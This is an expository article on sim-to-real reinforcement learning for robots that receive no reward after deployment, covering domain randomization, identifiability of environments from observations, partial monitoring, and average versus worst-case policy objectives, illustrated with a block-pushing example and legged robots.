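# Sim-to-real reinforcement learning when deployment gives no reward

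## What the simulator returns and what deployment returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment gives the program a numerical score, called the reward, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task, called an episode. The policy is the rule that turns the program's inputs into actions.

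Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks hardware, so engineers usually train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy it to the robot. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes this method, called sim-to-real transfer, as common in robotics. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports simulating about 92 days of a four-legged robot's experience in less than three hours on a single graphics card. A simulator can also score every action. *HandelBot* (2026), a paper on a robot hand that plays the piano, gives both reasons for starting in simulation, because fast parallel runs and frequent, informative rewards are hard to get in the real world.

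Once the policy runs on the real robot, it usually stops receiving rewards. Deployment without rewards means that the policy receives only observations, even though its behaviour can still be better or worse, as when a robot walks well or badly.

### A walking robot as a decision problem

*Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) trains the HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, to walk. The standard model of this task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the position and motion of the body and legs, and any relevant properties of the ground), a set of actions (twelve target joint angles), a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and either a fixed episode length $H$ or a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.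 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

When the commanded forward speed is $\bar v$, the HoneyBadger's reward at each step is

$$r = \max\left(r_{\text{track}} - 0.1\,\omega_{\text{yaw}}^2 - 10\,|\theta_{\text{pitch,roll}}|^2 - 0.0003\,|\tau|^2,\; 0\right).$$

The tracking term $r_{\text{track}}$ equals 1 when the forward speed is between $\bar v$ and $2\bar v$ and falls off on either side. The other terms penalize turning, tilting and motor torque. With a command of 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still has a tracking term of one half, so the reward separates walking from standing, but not by much.

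A robot can't read its state directly. The HoneyBadger's joint encoders and the inertial sensor in its trunk give noisy, partial readings called observations. An MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). One observation may not show whether the floor is slippery, but several in a row can show a foot sliding, so a good policy may need the history, the record of past observations and actions. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal use of the history as a belief, a probability distribution over states that the agent updates as it goes. They add that in practice a compact vector of features often replaces the belief.

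The environment parameters are the hidden quantities, such as friction or a sensor's bias, that distinguish one environment from another. Varying them in the simulator produces a simulator family. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, formalise the family as a set $\mathcal U$ of MDPs that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transitions. If one member is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the policy does not observe which, the result is a latent MDP. Domain randomization means training a single policy on such draws. Chen and colleagues assume that one member of the set, $\mathcal M^*$, is the real environment. This is a strong assumption, because Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that simulators seldom model at all, such as battery voltage that sags under load and parts that wear, and varying friction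 cannot reproduce them.

### Two feedback interfaces

Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott (2019), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback*, state the difference between simulator and deployment exactly. Write $o_h$, $a_h$ and $r_h$ for the observation, action and reward at step $h$. In a simulator, the choice of $a_h$ may depend on

$$(o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, o_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, r_{h-1}, o_h),$$

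while in the real world it may depend only on

$$(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, o_h).$$

The definition is not limited to robots on unfamiliar floors. In Zhong and colleagues' own model, the hidden dynamics are the same in every environment, but the observations and rewards for each state vary.

Dropping the $r$'s matters for training too, because a policy that learns in simulation to use its reward as an input loses that input at deployment. *Reward as Observation* (2026) trains policies that act on the reward signal. They transfer to environments whose observations look completely different, but only because the source and target environments return the same reward. The method then uses these policies to teach a second policy that needs only observations. When deployment gives no reward, it is safer to keep rewards out of the policy's input from the start, as Chen and colleagues do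 by using histories of only states and actions. The rewards still shape the policy during training.

Because deployment returns less information than the simulator, it also limits what a designer can aim for. Zhong and colleagues seek a policy that does well on average over the environments it might encounter. They note that doing well in one particular real environment would require feedback from that environment or much stronger assumptions linking it to the simulators. How much a policy can improve on average performance depends on identifiability, which is whether the data available in deployment can distinguish environments that call for different behaviour.

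The measure of success is the sim-to-real gap. Following Chen and colleagues, it is the return of the best policy for the real environment minus the return there of the policy $\pi$ trained in simulation:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal M^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}.$$

Other authors use "gap" differently. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a policy's simulated performance minus its real performance. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute size of that difference the performance gap, and reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. Suppose a policy returns 80 in simulation and 70 on the robot, and the best possible policy for that robot would return 75. The drop from simulation to the robot is 10, and the sim-to-real gap, measured against the best possible policy, is 5. A policy that makes the robot lie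 down both in simulation and in reality may show no drop and still have an enormous sim-to-real gap, so a small drop alone doesn't show that a policy is good. Both terms of the sim-to-real gap are real-world returns, so an operator without rewards cannot compute it. Theorems can bound it, and experimenters can estimate it with their own instruments.

### Where the reward goes

Whether a deployed robot truly lacks a reward depends on what its reward function takes as input.

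Sometimes the robot can sense everything the reward formula needs. Bohlinger and colleagues designed the HoneyBadger's reward this way, with torque measured at the joints and tilt by the inertial sensor, and the robot learned to walk on the real floor in eight minutes of training. In principle, learning can continue with nothing lost, but in practice the speed estimate is poor. Integrating the accelerometer alone works for a few seconds and then drifts. Adding an estimate from the leg joints stops the drift, but the result is systematically too low because the robot has no foot contact sensors and the calculation has to assume that all four feet are on the ground. The policy therefore improves an estimated reward that is close to the intended one but not identical.

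In other cases the reward depends on privileged information, meaning facts that the simulator or laboratory equipment can provide but the deployed policy cannot sense. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk from scratch in about two hours and 400 attempts. A motion capture system measured the robot's position, and a separate program computed rewards from the measurements. No such system is available outside the laboratory, and *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) gives this as its example of a reward that is missing on deployment. Reward functions written for simulators tend to depend even more on privileged information. The one in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), for a four-legged robot, penalises foot slippage and the squared force on each foot. The robot in *Rapid Locomotion*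 has only joint encoders and an inertial sensor, so it cannot measure either directly. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with humanoids, whose speed over the ground and external forces are easy to obtain in simulation but difficult or impossible to measure on board.

Other rewards depend on a human judgement, or on an outcome that arrives after the policy has finished acting. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, trained a robot arm to pull a sleeve onto a person's arm. Some parts of the reward for this task are easier to measure on a real robot than others. The robot can sense the force it applies, though noisily, from its joint torques. Progress along the arm was easy to compute in simulation from the positions of the cloth particles, but a real jacket has no such particles.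 Comfort is known to the wearer, and the researchers asked the 12 participants how they felt about the dressing, but a robot working in someone's home doesn't get those answers after each sleeve. In medicine, a policy that adjusts a chronic treatment chooses a dose today, but the outcome that matters may come months later, so no sensor can report it when the dose is chosen.

### What a missing reward is not

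A missing reward is different from a sparse one. In a sparse-reward task, the agent always receives a reward value, and even though it is nearly always zero, the zero is information. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows the difference with an agent in a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent assumes the best about whatever it has not tried. When it can see its rewards, it takes the small coin, gets less than it expected, tries elsewhere and ends up with the large one. When the value of both coins is hidden unless the agent presses a button that carries a penalty, it takes the small coin, sees no reward value, keeps its high estimate of that coin and returns to it forever. Giving the agent plenty of visible rewards in the empty cells does not fix this.

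Parisi and colleagues work with monitored MDPs, in which a "monitor" stands between the environment and the agent and passes on either the reward or a blank symbol, $\bot$. The reward exists even when the agent sees only $\bot$. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the task stays the same when a supervisor who has been handing out rewards leaves the room. Deployment without rewards is the extreme case in which the monitor always returns $\bot$, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem where rewards are never observable "hopeless". That is true for an agent that starts from scratch, but the agents here have already received rewards in the simulator for what the designer takes to be the same task, so their success depends on how much of what they learned there carries over.

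That dependence makes a wrong reward function a separate and more serious fault. Da and colleagues point out that researchers tend to design rewards around what the simulator offers, and so leave out real situations. The HoneyBadger's reward formula, for example, has no term for stepping on a cable. A policy could maximise that formula in a simulator with perfect physics and still do something its owner would hate.

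The simulator's physics can be wrong even when its reward function is exactly right. For example, the simulated floor may have too much grip. Deployment data can help correct this kind of error. Yang and colleagues observe that a change in dynamics, such as a faulty motor, shows up in the recorded states and actions, even without any reward. A penalty missing from the reward function does not show up there, because the robot moves just as the simulator predicted, so the data does little to correct a misspecified task.

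### Why ordinary learning stops

Reinforcement learning algorithms use the reward inside the update itself. Q-learning, one of the best known, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step revises it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Deployment supplies $s$, $a$ and $s'$ but not $r$. Putting zero in its place is worse than stopping. The update would treat every action as worthless, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the estimates would shrink towards zero, erasing what the simulator had taught.

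Policy-gradient methods fail at a different point in the arithmetic. They adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'} - V(s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. It compares the rewards that followed the action with $V(s_t)$, the return the algorithm expected. Deployment gives no rewards, so even with an estimate of $V$ from the simulator and a million logged steps, the algorithm cannot compute $A$ or determine the sign of the update.

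Because deployment returns no reward, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) drop the reward objective once their policy leaves training in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*. For the same reason, Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, rules out fine-tuning by reinforcement learning in the target environment, even though the task there is unchanged. A policy can still adapt without reward, in the wide sense of changing its behaviour in response to deployment data. It can do so through its memory, through an inferred variable such as an estimate of friction, or through new weights computed from some other signal.

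### What may still be available

Deployments without rewards differ in what else they supply, and the methods follow in order of how much they ask for.

In the most restricted setting, the designer gets no data from the real environment before deployment and must produce a finished policy from the simulator family alone. Chen and colleagues analyse this setting. Their policies may use memory to respond to what they observe during deployment, but they learn how to respond entirely in simulation.

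There may also be unlabelled real data: observations or transitions recorded in the real environment beforehand, without rewards. Zhong and colleagues use real samples only to estimate how observations are distributed. Hao and colleagues ran their simulation-trained dressing policy 192 times on eight people and recorded camera and force data without scores. Such data can show where the simulator is wrong, or which member of the family the real environment resembles.

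A deployed policy also produces data as it runs, and a designer can add a step that uses them. Hansen and colleagues update part of the network after every action by training it to predict, from the camera images before and after a movement, which action the robot took. The robot has a record of its actions, so the correct answer is always available. These data reflect current conditions in the deployment environment, but the robot has to act while it collects them, and a bad early guess may make a walking robot fall.

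Finally, deployment may return some reward, either a substitute or the true reward some of the time. Hu and colleagues put their humanoid on a treadmill that adjusts to its pace and used the belt's speed in place of the robot's own. Hao and colleagues had a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images, compare pairs of pictures for dressing progress, then trained a reward function on the answers. In Parisi and colleagues' corridor, the agent can observe the true reward if it accepts a penalty for using the button. A substitute makes ordinary reinforcement learning possible again, but the policy tends to exploit whatever the substitute fails to capture.

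## Deciding whether observations can reveal the right behaviour

Unlabelled data and adaptation during operation help only if the observations carry information about which behaviour is right. A designer can check this before training anything, starting with whether any two environments in the simulator family require different actions. If none do, the robot never needs to know which environment it is in. If some do, the designer has to find out whether those environments also produce different observations. A policy with memory can exploit such a difference, but if there is none, more training does not help.

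### One push in two possible worlds

Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it stops on a mark. The table is either slippery or rough, with equal probability. Only a gentle push works on the slippery table, and only a hard push works on the rough one. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the robot cannot sense where the block stopped. If it guesses which push to use, its average reward is 0.5.

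The robot can also nudge the block first and measure the resistance. A full push is too quick for the force sensor to read. The nudge reduces the reward by 0.1 and identifies the friction correctly 90% of the time. Nudging and then choosing the matching push gives an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Now suppose the friction is the same in both worlds and only the owner's wishes differ. In one world the owner wants the block on a near mark, which takes a gentle push, and in the other on a far mark, which takes a hard push. The nudge feels the same in both worlds, so a robot that nudges still has to guess, and it earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

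The differences grow if the robot makes ten attempts in the same world:

| What the robot does | Friction differs, one attempt | Friction differs, ten attempts | Wanted mark differs, one attempt | Wanted mark differs, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Nudges once, then pushes | 0.8 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Sees its reward after each push | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

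A robot that sees its reward has to guess only once, so it earns 9.5 out of 10 points on average over ten attempts. When friction differs, a robot can do about as well from observations by nudging twice, and a third time only if the first two readings disagree, provided the errors of separate nudges are independent. When the wanted mark differs, extra nudges don't help because they don't reveal which mark is wanted.

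### What has to differ

Two environments are indistinguishable if every policy produces the same distribution of observations and actions in both. This is a problem only when no single policy is best in both. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, proves a version of this for agents that merge some histories when compressing them. Merging is harmless exactly when the merged histories share a best action. Likewise, a robot doesn't need to distinguish a friction of 0.70 from 0.72 if the same push works for both.

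Suppose the policy observes the full state and all environments share one reward function of state and action, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. Two indistinguishable environments then have the same transitions wherever the robot can go, so every policy earns the same return in both. Ambiguity can therefore be harmful only if the reward function differs between environments or depends on something the observations leave out, such as where the block stopped.

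A changing reward function is harmless if some observation changes with it. For example, each target speed for a walking robot defines a different reward, but if the robot receives the target as an input, its observations identify the reward. Zhong and colleagues let rewards vary across environments and avoid ambiguity about which reward applies by assuming that the distribution of observations determines the environment's hidden parameter.

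Identifiability also depends on which alternatives the designer considers possible. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) describes two tasks, one with its reward inside a blue circle and the other inside a yellow one. If the recordings from each task visit only that task's own circle, a single environment that rewards both circles explains all the data, and no amount of such data separates the tasks. The same can happen with the push. If the simulator family contains only a slippery table and a rough one, low measured resistance means the table is slippery. Once the designer adds force sensors that read too low, it could also mean a rough table and a bad sensor. Widening the family makes it more realistic, but it can also make the observations the policy relied on ambiguous.

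### The least that ambiguity can cost

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, put a number on the loss. Take two worlds that share a state, and two actions. In world 1 the second action is worse than the first by at least $\delta$, and in world 2 the first is worse than the second by at least $\delta$. A policy that sees only the state must choose the first action with some probability $p$, and $p$ is the same in both worlds. Its expected losses are therefore

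$$\text{loss in world 1} \ge (1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \text{loss in world 2} \ge p\,\delta.$$

The right-hand sides add up to $\delta$, so in at least one world the policy loses $\delta/2$ or more. More simulation can make the estimates of both actions exact in both worlds, but the policy must still use the same $p$ in each. In the push example $\delta$ is 1, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the loss from guessing. Han and Feng add that the same argument applies to safety limits. If the action that respects the limit differs between the worlds, the policy will sometimes break it in one of them.

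Han and Feng prove this for policies without memory. The result also holds for a policy that uses its whole history if the two worlds are indistinguishable, because $p$ is then the same in both. If the worlds differ a little, the policy may choose the first action with probability $p_1$ in world 1 and $p_2$ in world 2. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of histories, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then $p_1 - p_2 \le D$, the two losses add up to at least $\delta(1-D)$, and at least one of them is at least $\delta(1-D)/2$. If a nudge gives the reading "slippery" 90% of the time on one table and 10% on the other, $D$ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the nudging robot's failure rate.

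*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a related bound for programs that certify states as safe while a system runs. There too, a partial difference between worlds loosens the limit only in proportion to that difference. Under the paper's formula for sensors with Gaussian noise, faint evidence accumulates slowly. If even the most informative manoeuvre shifts a reading by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, $n$ readings give a $D$ of at most $0.05\sqrt n$, so matching the single nudge's $D$ of 0.8 takes at least 256 readings.

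The $\delta/2$ bound need not hold when the policy has more than two actions, because Han and Feng's proof assumes only two. For example, a medium push that succeeds 80% of the time on either table loses 0.2 in each world instead of 0.5. With more actions, the smallest sum of any one action's losses in the two worlds replaces $\delta$. It is therefore worth looking for a compromise action before concluding that a task is impossible without rewards.

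Han and Feng's remedy is a policy that infers which environment it is in, but their inference network takes rewards and safety costs as input along with transitions. In a deployment without rewards, the network would have to work from transitions alone, which cannot help if the environments differ only in their rewards.

### When only the reward differs

In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) study reward-mixing MDPs, which are latent MDPs whose $M$ environments have the same transitions and differ only in their reward functions. The agent sees its rewards during the episode, so it has more information than a deployed robot that gets no reward.

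Learning is hard even so. Kwon (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, gave the first efficient algorithm for two reward functions, with a number of training episodes that grows as $S^2A^2$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The 2022 algorithm handles any $M$, but its number of episodes grows as $(SA)^{d}$, where $d$ is the smaller of $2M-1$ and the episode length. With three reward functions and 100 state-action pairs, that factor is already ten billion. Much of this growth is unavoidable, since Kwon and colleagues also prove that some problems need at least $(SA)^{\Omega(\sqrt M)}/\epsilon^2$ episodes for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. (The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times".)

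Sometimes no amount of data recovers the hidden reward functions. Separating them requires several rewards from the same state and action within one episode, and in some tasks the agent never visits the same state twice. Kwon and colleagues show that a good policy can be found without recovering them. Any model that produces nearly the same trajectories as the true one under every policy is enough. The trajectories include the rewards, so a policy that does well in the model also does well in reality.

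That argument breaks down when the trajectories contain no rewards. Two models can then agree on every trajectory while one pays for the near mark and the other for the far one. The history never changes the odds, and if $w_m$ is the probability of reward function $R_m$ at the start of an episode, it is still $w_m$ at the end. Every policy's expected return equals its return in an ordinary MDP with the averaged reward

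$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_{m} w_m R_m(s,a).$$

The hard learning problem becomes easy, but its solution performs poorly. In the push example, both pushes have an average reward of 0.5, so neither is better to learn.

A branch of learning theory called partial monitoring gives a general test for such cases. It studies repeated decisions in which the learner receives some signal instead of its reward or loss, and it measures regret, the amount lost over $n$ rounds compared with the best single action. Write $L_{ao}$ for the loss of action $a$ under outcome $o$, and $\Phi_{co}$ for the signal that action $c$ returns under that outcome. A game is globally observable, in the definition that *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) uses, if for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$ there is a function $w$ with

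$$\sum_c w(c, \Phi_{co}) = L_{ao} - L_{bo} \quad \text{for every outcome } o.$$

In other words, the learner can work out which of two actions is better from the signals alone, if necessary by taking other actions. Suppose the nudge's signal is always correct. When friction differs, let $w$ be −1 for a nudge that reads "slippery", +1 for one that reads "rough" and 0 for everything else. On each table, $w$ then equals the gentle push's loss minus the hard push's loss. When the wanted mark differs, every action returns the same signal in both worlds, so any $w$ gives the same value in both. No $w$ can match the loss difference, which is −1 in one world and +1 in the other.

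*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes a classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes, where an adversary may choose a new outcome each round. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee over $n$ rounds is zero or grows as $\sqrt n$, $n^{2/3}$ or $n$. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls these classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. If friction may change every round, the push is a hard game, because pushes return no signal and the learner has to keep losing points on nudges to get one. If the mark is unknown, the game is hopeless, and a robot that makes 100 pushes should expect to lose 50 points.

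The designer can solve this problem by adding information, and Huang's analysis shows how much that information is worth. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, a wrong choice loses $r$ in reward per attempt, and the robot will make $T$ attempts. A check that always identifies the right world is then worth $\frac{Tr}{2}(1-D)$, where $D$ measures how well the free observations already separate the worlds. For ten pushes with an unknown mark, the check is worth 5 points. A designer can use this figure to decide whether to label the block, ask the owner, or provide an occasional reward like those in monitored MDPs.

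### How quickly observations can identify the environment

When the worlds do look different, the remaining question is how much return the robot loses while finding out which behaviour is right. Huang answers this for a finite list of known environments, with tests that reduce a reward the robot never sees. Each reading gives evidence for the true world against a rival, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the reading's probabilities in the two worlds. The plan that loses the least reward mixes tests so that the evidence against every rival that needs a different answer reaches the required level. For the nudge, the evidence per reading is $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76. To be right 99% of the time in either world, the robot needs about 4.5 units, so it must nudge at least 2.6 times on average and lose 0.26 in reward. If no test separates the true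 world from a rival that needs a different answer, the robot can never be sure, however many tests it runs.

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, consider robots that must travel to the place where a test is possible. The designer knows $M$ environments in full but not which of them the robot is in. The paper assumes that for any two environments there is at least one state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least $\lambda$ in total, and that the robot can reach every state within half an episode on average. The algorithm, adapted from Chen and colleagues, compares candidate environments two at a time. It finds the state and action where the two differ most, sends the robot there repeatedly, and discards the candidate under which the recorded next states are less likely. When one candidate remains,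 the robot follows that environment's best policy. The comparisons use only next states, so the method works unchanged when deployment gives no reward.

Over $E$ episodes of $H$ steps, this costs a total return on the order of

$$\frac{H M^2 \log(ME)}{\lambda^4},$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The cost hardly grows with $E$, because most of it falls at the beginning. The dependence on $M$ is more worrying. Mutti and Tamar prove that any algorithm must lose on the order of $HM\log(E)/\lambda$ under these assumptions, so the price rises at least in proportion to the number of candidates. Friction varies continuously, which makes that number very large.

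The factor $M^2$ shrinks when the environments have extra structure. If 100 environments fall into ten clusters of ten, and one test can tell a cluster from the rest, the factor drops from $M^2 = 10{,}000$ to $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. If there is always a test that splits the remaining candidates with at most 60% on either side, nine rounds of tests are enough. A revealing policy, a single behaviour that collects the distinguishing data whatever the environment is, is better still. Mutti and Tamar's example is a robot on dark terrain that lights a torch before choosing its direction. For a walking robot, a short sequence of varied steps at the start might serve the same purpose.

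Some tasks give the robot only one episode. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, ask how long that episode must be. They assume that the candidates differ by at least $\lambda$, in total variation distance, after every action in every state, so that the robot gathers evidence whatever it does. To name the right one of $L$ environments with error at most $\epsilon$, it then needs on the order of

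$$\frac{\log(L/\epsilon)}{\lambda^2}$$

steps. With ten environments and an error of 1%, this gives about 28 steps when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and about 690 when it is 0.1, up to a constant factor. They also prove that when episodes are much shorter than this, no algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from a reasonable number of samples.

Whether such a theorem applies to a real deployment depends on what the state includes. When rewards depend on the hidden environment, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues suggest adding the latest reward to the state. The environments may then satisfy the separation condition only because their rewards differ, in which case the guarantee does not hold for a robot that receives no reward. The designer can test for this by removing the reward from the state and checking the condition again.

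### Best on average or best in the worst case

If no practical test can tell the worlds apart, the designer has to choose how to divide the loss among owners. Suppose that 70% of owners want the far mark. Always pushing hard gives the best average reward, 0.7, but earns nothing for the other 30% of owners. Tossing a fair coin before each push to decide whether to push hard gives the best worst case, because it earns an average of 0.5 for every owner.

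A company that runs a thousand robots and counts successes would naturally maximise the average, as domain randomization already does. The weakness of this aim is that it depends on the prior, the probabilities the designer assigns to the worlds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists the need for a known prior as the main difference from rules that minimise the worst regret. In practice the prior is often just the range of parameters an engineer typed into the simulator. If only 30% of owners turn out to want the far mark, the hard-pushing robot earns 0.3, while the coin-tossing robot still earns 0.5.

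*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits a policy's expected regret under a given prior into the regret that even the best policy for that prior incurs and the regret that a better policy would avoid. In the original push with two equally likely marks, half a point of regret is unavoidable, and a useless nudge adds an avoidable 0.1. Without this split, a designer might keep retraining a policy to remove regret that training cannot reduce.

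Chen and colleagues connect the two aims with a guarantee. Suppose some policy comes within $C$ of the best possible return in each of $M$ equally likely environments. The policy with the best average return then has a sim-to-real gap of at most $MC$ in any of them. The first policy's gaps add up to at most $MC$, and the best-average policy's gaps add up to no more than that. Since none of those gaps is negative, no single one can exceed $MC$. The guarantee is strong when the robot can identify its environment, because $C$ is then small. With two indistinguishable marks, $C$ is 0.5 and the bound is 1, and a policy that always pushes hard loses a full point when the owner wants the near mark.

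The argument for the worst-case aim is clearest when success is all or nothing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) constructs a game in which one policy succeeds in every environment with an average score of 75, while five others average 80 but do not always succeed. Maximising the average does not select the policy that always succeeds, however the environments are weighted. Minimising the largest regret selects a policy that always succeeds, if one exists.

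Choosing a policy only by its lowest return can fail if the task is impossible in even one world. If the family contains a table on which the block is stuck fast, every policy has a worst return of 0, so the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible in the same world. Every policy has zero regret on that table, so the table doesn't affect a choice based on regret.

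Worst-case training can also reduce performance under ordinary conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy optimised over widely different dynamics may move cautiously even on the nominal robot. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a compromise called EPOpt, which maximises the average over only the worst-performing fraction of simulators. Changing that fraction lets the designer move between optimising the average and optimising the worst case. I expect most designers would accept the average for a sorting robot that can retry a failed push. The worst case is easier to defend for a robot that dresses people, because good results with other wearers do not help the person it hurts.

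Ambiguous worlds can also stop worst-case training from teaching the agent to solve unambiguous ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for missing it, so the best the agent can do is toss a coin, which gives a regret of 1 in each maze. The family also contains mazes that the agent could learn to solve, where the regret never exceeds 0.9. A training procedure that always picks the environments with the highest regret ends up using only the two T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and never trains it on the others.

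Beukman and colleagues freeze the policy's behaviour on every history that can occur in the T-mazes, train on the remaining environments by the same worst-case rule, and repeat until they have covered every environment. They prove that this preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the largest regret among the remaining environments. They acknowledge that the full loop is infeasible for a large family of environments, so their algorithm, ReMiDi, is a proof of concept. The method also works only when the solvable environments produce observations that the ambiguous ones do not.

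## Training one policy across many simulators

A designer with no data from the real environment still has the simulator family and the rewards it computes. Domain randomization uses both to produce one finished policy. The designer varies the simulator from episode to episode and trains the policy to maximize average return, hoping the real environment will behave like one more variation.

### The procedure

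The designer starts with a nominal simulator that matches the real system as closely as measurements and manufacturers' data allow, then gives each parameter that remains uncertain a range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) does this for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Its randomized baseline multiplies ground friction and the mass of each body part by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, shifts the centres of mass by up to 3 cm, changes motor strength by up to 20%, delays commands by up to 10 milliseconds and gives the robot random shoves.

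Training then repeats three steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw a set of parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $\nu$, often uniform over the ranges, and configure the simulator with it.
2. Run the current policy to the end of the episode with $\xi$ fixed. The policy receives observations and its own past actions. The reward goes only to the learning algorithm.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

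The target is the policy with the best average return over the draws:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M_\xi}\right].$$

Cha and colleagues run 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 10,000 updates, or about 983 million steps, which equals 91 days of walking at 125 actions per second. Constantly changing the simulator also makes learning harder. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025), on powertrain vibration, calls this a serious problem and pairs the learner with a conventional controller.

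The parameters stay fixed within an episode so that the policy can infer them from the history. If the simulator drew a new friction at every step, past steps would carry no information about the next step's friction. A recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, gives the policy a memory of the history. Cha and colleagues' network compresses this history into 24 numbers. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that a controller trained against fresh variations at every step is robust mainly in an average sense. Changing a simulator's visual features more often can help, however. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead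 of once per episode, raised success on the real robot by roughly 3–8%.

### What the average guarantees

Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this procedure. The family contains $M$ equally likely simulators, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$ over an episode of $H$ steps. Training finds the best policy with memory, $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$, for the resulting latent MDP. This policy's action at each step is unknown, but no other policy has a higher average return. Chen and colleagues therefore construct a base policy whose losses are easy to calculate, and prove that $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ cannot be much worse.

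The link between the two is the $MC$ guarantee from the previous section, and its proof also covers simulators with unequal probabilities. Let $w_m$ be the probability of simulator $m$ and $g_m(\pi)$ the gap of policy $\pi$ there, that is, the best return in that simulator minus the return of $\pi$. Suppose the base policy $\hat\pi$ has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator, and let $*$ mark the simulator that matches reality. The best returns don't depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average gap. This gives

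$$w_*\, g_*(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \;\le\; \sum_m w_m\, g_m(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \;\le\; \sum_m w_m\, g_m(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C.$$

The first inequality holds because the dropped terms are nonnegative. Dividing by $w_*$ gives a gap of at most $C/w_*$, which is $MC$ when all $M$ simulators are equally likely.

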